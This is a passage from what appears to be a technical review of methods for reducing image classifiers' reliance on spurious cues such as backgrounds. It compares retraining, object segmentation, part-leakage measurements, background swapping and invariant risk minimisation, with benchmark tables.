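The methods were not compared under equal conditions. The teacher in CFKD was a network trained on balanced data, so it supplied knowledge that the other methods lacked. Both researchers had also worked on CFKD before. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already biased. Last-layer retraining had no held-out pictures. On most datasets it used only 32 training pictures, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already. On a dataset of ovarian follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group, it scored 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. With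 about 150 test pictures, that difference could easily be due to chance. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how well the methods correct an existing model when there are very few exceptions than of which method is best in general.

Scarce data also made it hard to choose settings. In the datasets with two small groups, the validation set contained four exceptions in total. A model that guessed on each would get all four right one time in 16, so a search over many settings will probably produce some that look good by luck. For P-ClArC on one of the hair-colour datasets, validation accuracy was highest when the correction came after the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another.

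Group labels were also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find the groups, but they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets and usually had to pick out the clusters by hand. In one case, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six had one. CFKD avoids this step but requires the most computing, because it generates several edited pictures for each original. On one version of the tissue dataset, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why, because judging the edited pictures takes expert knowledge of tissue.

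On that dataset, last-layer retraining had the highest accuracy of the five methods when averaged over groups, although it came last overall. Bell and colleagues reported in 2024 that benchmarks for spurious correlations often disagree about which method is best. The amount of data can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues and Delzer and Bender both used last-layer retraining to stop networks from judging hair colour by gender in CelebA. With the full dataset and held-out pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. With eight training pictures per group, it fell from 38.2% to 35.8% on one version of the data and rose from 40.6% to 41.8% on the other.

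## Building objects and causes into the representation

Most retraining methods need pictures that break the correlation, or someone who knows what the cue is. A more ambitious proposal is to represent the bird and the pond separately, so that a classifier can use the bird and ignore the pond. A developer can cut out the object before encoding it, or vary the background during training so that it no longer helps predict the label. Another approach is to look for features whose link to the label stays the same wherever the pictures come from.

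### Cutting out the object

Object-centric learning tries to give each object in a picture its own representation. Many of its methods use vectors called slots, each of which comes to represent one region of the picture. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that segmentation programs now separate objects better than slots do. In synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, one program scored 63.8% on a measure of how well its outlines matched the true ones, compared with 29.9% for the best slot method.

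Their own method, which they also used to remove the backgrounds from CounterAnimals, needs no further training. A segmentation program divides the picture into segments and discards tiny ones and those that cover most of the picture's edge. CLIP encodes each remaining segment separately, again enlarged and placed on a plain grey background. The method then has to choose which segment to classify.

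Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a segment. One takes the segment for which five CLIP models' predictions have the lowest average uncertainty. The other takes the segment that gives the correct label its highest probability, which requires knowing that label in advance. They included the second to see how well the method would work if the choice of segment were almost perfect. The figures for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracies.

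| Benchmark | Complete picture | Least uncertain segment | Segment chosen with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The last column could be misleading because choosing with the correct label gives the classifier several chances. If a picture had three segments and the classifier guessed between two labels on each, at least one guess would be right 87.5% of the time. On Waterbirds, however, the true outlines of the birds gave 96.7%, and the method chose something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled pictures, so the 96.0% is a fair estimate of what a good choice of segment would achieve. Rubinstein and colleagues report this check only for Waterbirds.

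Without the correct label, the gain on Waterbirds was only 3.2 points, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell. Choosing the segment with the highest probability from a single CLIP model gave 78.6% on Waterbirds, worse than using the complete picture. High confidence is a poor sign that a segment shows the object, since a strip of water may also produce a confident "waterbird". Finding the outlines is therefore easier than deciding which one matters, and the model can return to the shortcut when it makes that decision.

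Removing the background also worked better than pointing out the object to the model. AlphaCLIP, which still receives the background, rose only from 79.8% to 89.1% on Waterbirds, even when the correct label was used to help choose the segment.

### Leakage between the parts of an object

Many models that are said to reason about parts encode the whole picture first and select a region afterwards. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts attributes that people can check, such as "has a black bill", and then uses them to name the species. If the model is a transformer, its patches have already exchanged information by the time a region is selected. A bill colour predicted from patches on the head can therefore depend on other parts of the picture, even though a user will assume that the information came from the head.

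Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much information about one part of an object ends up in the representation of another. They used CelebA's faces and the bird photographs from CUB, both of which come with labels for attributes such as a hat or a wing colour. A program divided each face or bird into parts. For each part, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all parts, and measured its average precision. They then calculated

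part specificity = precision from the matching part − precision from the other parts

and averaged the result over the parts. If the head predicts the bill's colour with a precision of 0.40 and the other parts average 0.38, the specificity for the head is 0.02.

A value can be low even when no information has leaked. Birds with black heads often have black wings, so a representation containing only the wing could still predict the colour of the head. To separate such correlations from leakage, Aniraj and colleagues compared two ways of representing a part. In late masking, the encoder processes the complete picture, and the part's representation is the average of its patch tokens. In early masking, the encoder processes each part in isolation. Each part has its own copy of the class token, which in every layer can attend only to that part's patches. Any information about the head in the wing's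 representation must then come from the wing itself or the shape of its mask, so early masking shows how specific the parts could be without leakage. The table gives part specificity for five of the seven encoders that the researchers tested both ways.

| Encoder | CelebA, late | CelebA, early | CUB, late | CUB, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.036 | 0.266 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| DINOv2 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.032 | 0.062 |
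| CLIP | 0.040 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| CLIPpy | 0.037 | 0.261 | 0.027 | 0.057 |
| MAE | 0.061 | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.040 |

Early masking increased specificity for every encoder. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase on CUB as about threefold, but their figures range from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3. On CelebA the increase was between 4 and 15 times. The researchers suggest that the attributes of a bird's parts are more closely correlated than those of a face, where wearing a hat does little to predict smiling. That would limit specificity on CUB even without leakage.

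CLIPpy leaked about as much as CLIP, although it was much less sensitive to backgrounds in Ranasinghe and colleagues' tests. An encoder can therefore keep an object fairly separate from its surroundings while still mixing the object's own parts.

The control isn't perfect. The encoders were trained on complete pictures and may miss some of the information in an isolated wing, which would exaggerate the leakage. But the masks came from a program that used the whole picture, so the outline of the hair might reveal a hat, which could make the leakage look smaller. Neither problem is likely to explain differences as large as those on CelebA.

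The results cast doubt on the common inference that a model uses only the parts of a picture its attention map highlights. A model can put all its attention on the head in the last layer and still use information from the wing, because the head's tokens already contain it. Darcet and colleagues had found information about the whole picture in a few background patches, but here ordinary parts of the object share information with each other. Penalising attention outside a region would not prevent this sharing.

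#### Chest X-rays

Aniraj and colleagues also tested encoders on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. A condition such as fluid can appear in several places, so part specificity doesn't apply. Instead, they found the part that gave the highest score for a condition and checked whether it overlapped the area radiologists had marked. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking, averaged over ten conditions. For DINOv3, the figures were 49% and 57%.

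The average combines very different results. RAD-DINO's rate rose from 40% to 90% for a collapsed lung but fell from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. All the rates for a collapsed lung are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test set contained only about ten such cases.

The researchers then built a two-stage model. The first stage finds the parts using the whole picture, and the second encodes each part in isolation and predicts the conditions. The best version uses strict masks to compute its answer but lets training adjust them as if their edges were gradual. Its highest-scoring part overlapped the marked area in 76% of cases, compared with 58% for a model with only the first stage.

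Some of this improvement may come from larger parts, because any overlap counts as a success. The one-stage model often confined its parts to the left lung, while the best two-stage model found parts that covered both lungs. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between 53% and 62%, because both figures use the same masks.

The second stage roughly doubled the computation, and speed fell from 310 to 143 pictures a second. The table shows how it also affected accuracy, measured as mean average precision for CelebA and CUB, and as AUC multiplied by 100 for CheXpert.

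| Evidence used | CelebA | CUB | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage model, complete picture | 72.0 | 34.7 | 87.6 |
| Second stage, isolated parts | 63.5 | 34.2 | 81.0 |
| Both stages combined | 73.9 | 36.3 | 88.4 |

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with isolated parts to the loss of shortcuts, but isolating the parts probably also removes useful evidence. For example, doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing it with the width of the chest, and a model that sees only the heart can't make that comparison.

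Adding the two stages' scores more than restored the accuracy, but the combined answer again uses the unmasked picture. A hospital that used the combined model for its higher AUC would lose the guarantee that the answer came from the marked part. The comparison also somewhat favours the two-stage model, because the researchers trained its second-stage encoder on the task but kept the one-stage model's encoder fixed.

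### Swapping backgrounds during training

Cutting out objects takes extra computation for every new picture. A developer can avoid this by separating objects from backgrounds only in the training pictures and recombining them, so that the finished model accepts ordinary photographs as input. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on random backgrounds was an early example, but its training relied on ImageNet's existing annotations to locate the objects.

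*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reduced the work of marking objects. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking the bird in 287 pictures, about 6% of the training set, on a grid of 16 by 16 squares. A small network learned from these pictures to find the bird in all the others. A second program filled the hole each bird left in its background. During training, the method repeatedly pasted a randomly rotated, resized and shifted bird onto a random background, keeping the bird's label.

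The method picks "waterbird" or "landbird" at random and then takes a background from a picture with that label. Because 95% of the original backgrounds match their birds, this gives each bird an almost equal chance of a water or land background. The method works without information about which backgrounds show water.

Roder and Schweighofer compared their method with several others, including an earlier one from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021). Like theirs, it changes the background behind an object, but it also adds pictures with the object missing and penalises the model for still giving the original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, first with the usual training set and then with one that has no mismatched birds.

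| Method | Usual training set | No mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining emphasise pictures that break the correlation, so they can't correct it when there are none. Background swapping creates such pictures, and its accuracy hardly changed when the original data had none. The result was similar with a vision transformer, at 90.8% and 89.8%.

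Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background worked almost as well as using a generative model. The accuracy of the masks mattered more than the quality of the fill. Marking some background as bird caused only a slight loss, but missing the bird's edges sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, perhaps because pieces of the old bird remained in the new background.

Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test because its test pictures are also composites and so resemble the training pictures. Chang and colleagues had left background swapping out of their ImageNet-9 comparison for this reason. The method also helped on pictures that an image generator had produced whole. On Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures in six kinds of surroundings, it raised worst-group accuracy in five of six versions, in one case from 34.5% to 72.5%, and made no difference in the easiest. On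 generated pictures of vehicles, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

None of these benchmarks uses ordinary photographs. Chang and colleagues tested their methods on pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in the American Southwest, using new locations for the test. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 70.2. Changing backgrounds and removing animals raised it to at most 72.3, and the best combination with a penalty on gradients outside the animal reached 74.0. These gains are much smaller than on Waterbirds, and results varied by one or two points between runs. Locations also differ in lighting and in how much of an animal is hidden, which a new background doesn't necessarily correct.

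Ignoring the background can lower accuracy where the background would help. In Chang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, their best combination raised accuracy on mismatched birds from 76.1% to 90.6% but lowered it on matched birds from 98.4% to 94.8%. A developer might accept this for a classifier that must work anywhere, but not for one that will be used only on birds in their usual habitat. This trade-off doesn't always occur. On ImageNet-9, shuffling the background's pixels during training improved accuracy both when the test background suited the object and when it didn't, probably because the network also learned more about the objects from the additional pictures.

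Chang and colleagues also checked whether networks that focused more on the object were more accurate. On mismatched birds, the overlap between a network's heat map and the bird explained only about 8% of the variation in accuracy. Of the networks they compared, the one trained with a strong gradient penalty had the best overlap and the lowest accuracy. A developer who used heat maps to judge whether a network had stopped relying on the background could therefore choose the wrong network.

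### Looking for features that stay reliable

Separating the bird from its background leaves every cue that lies on the bird. If someone photographed all the waterbirds with one camera and all the landbirds with another, differences in colour and sharpness would remain inside the birds' outlines. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method doesn't address features entangled with the object or a reliance on texture.

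Causal representation learning aims for a more general separation by trying to recover the variables that produced a picture, such as the kind of bird, its habitat and the camera, and how they affect one another. Léon Bottou points out on his page *causality for machine learning from graphs to invariance* that a diagram of causes can hardly be drawn for individual pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore replaced the diagram with a test of stability in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The test uses several collections of pictures, called environments, in which the same objects appear with different biases. Features that predict the label in the same way in every environment are better candidates for causes than features whose relation to the label changes.

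Let Φ be the encoder, w the classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, solves

min over Φ and w of Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄ for every e

The first part is ordinary training on all environments together. The condition adds that refitting the classifier in any single environment, while keeping the encoder fixed, would not improve performance in that environment.

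For example, suppose the background indicates the correct label in 95% of pictures from one country and 80% from another, while the bill does so in 90% of pictures from both. With logistic loss, the best weight for a classifier that uses only the background is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 in the first country and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so a representation of the background fails the condition. For the bill, the best weight is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in both countries. IRM would therefore choose the bill, although the background is more accurate in the first country. The developer needs to know only which country each picture came from, not its background.

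Checking the condition means solving one training problem inside another, which is impractical for a deep network. The usual version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero when rescaling the model's output slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment. If the output is the background feature times a constant k, the penalty is zero at k = 2.94 in the first country and at k = 1.39 in the second. It is zero in both only at k = 0, where the model ignores the background.

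#### What the environments must reveal

The argument fails if the spurious correlation is equally strong in both countries, because water would then pass the test as easily as a duck's bill. Some world-induced correlations, such as the one between ducks and water, may be too stable for IRM to detect.

Two environments may also be too few, even if they differ. Suppose water has an average value of 3 for waterbirds in one country and 1 in the other, while reeds average 1 and 3. For landbirds, the averages are the same but negative. Each feature's relation to the label changes between countries, but the sum of the two features averages 4 for waterbirds and -4 for landbirds in both. If the scatter around these averages is also the same, IRM will accept the sum. A third country where both features average 1 for waterbirds would rule it out, because the sum there averages only 2. With more spurious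 features, the developer generally needs more environments. The original guarantee covers only linear models and, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains, requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

Later theory was mostly unfavourable to IRM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification under a fairly general model of how features arise. In the linear case, the best solution to the IRM problem more often fails than succeeds in finding the ideal stable classifier. In the non-linear case, IRM can fail badly unless the test data are sufficiently similar to the training data, which is a serious objection because IRM was meant for test data that differ.

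Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that even on very simple tasks like those that motivated IRMv1, its penalty can miss the stable feature and produce a model that does worse in new environments than one trained the ordinary way. They trace this to the difference between the full condition and IRMv1, its practical substitute, which checks only one kind of change to the classifier. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and small samples make them worse.

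Experimental results have been mixed. Coloured MNIST is a common test for IRM, but *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which IRM did worse than ordinary training on some versions of it. On more realistic datasets, Koh and colleagues found in 2021 that neither IRM nor Group DRO consistently outperformed ordinary training, according to *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021). That paper also describes IRM as hard to optimise when λ is poorly chosen.

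*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) is more favourable to IRM, reporting an advantage on all but one of a set of test datasets. It also suggests why a large benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found no advantage. If people label pictures in much the same way in every environment, the relation between a complete picture and its label hardly changes, and ordinary training may do just as well. IRM also needs the same representations to occur in more than one environment, because it compares how often a given representation has each label in different environments.

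The second condition could be a problem for medical images. Zech and colleagues' network identified which hospital almost every X-ray came from, so an encoder could easily place the two hospitals' pictures in separate regions. IRM could then learn a different rule for each hospital without violating its own condition.
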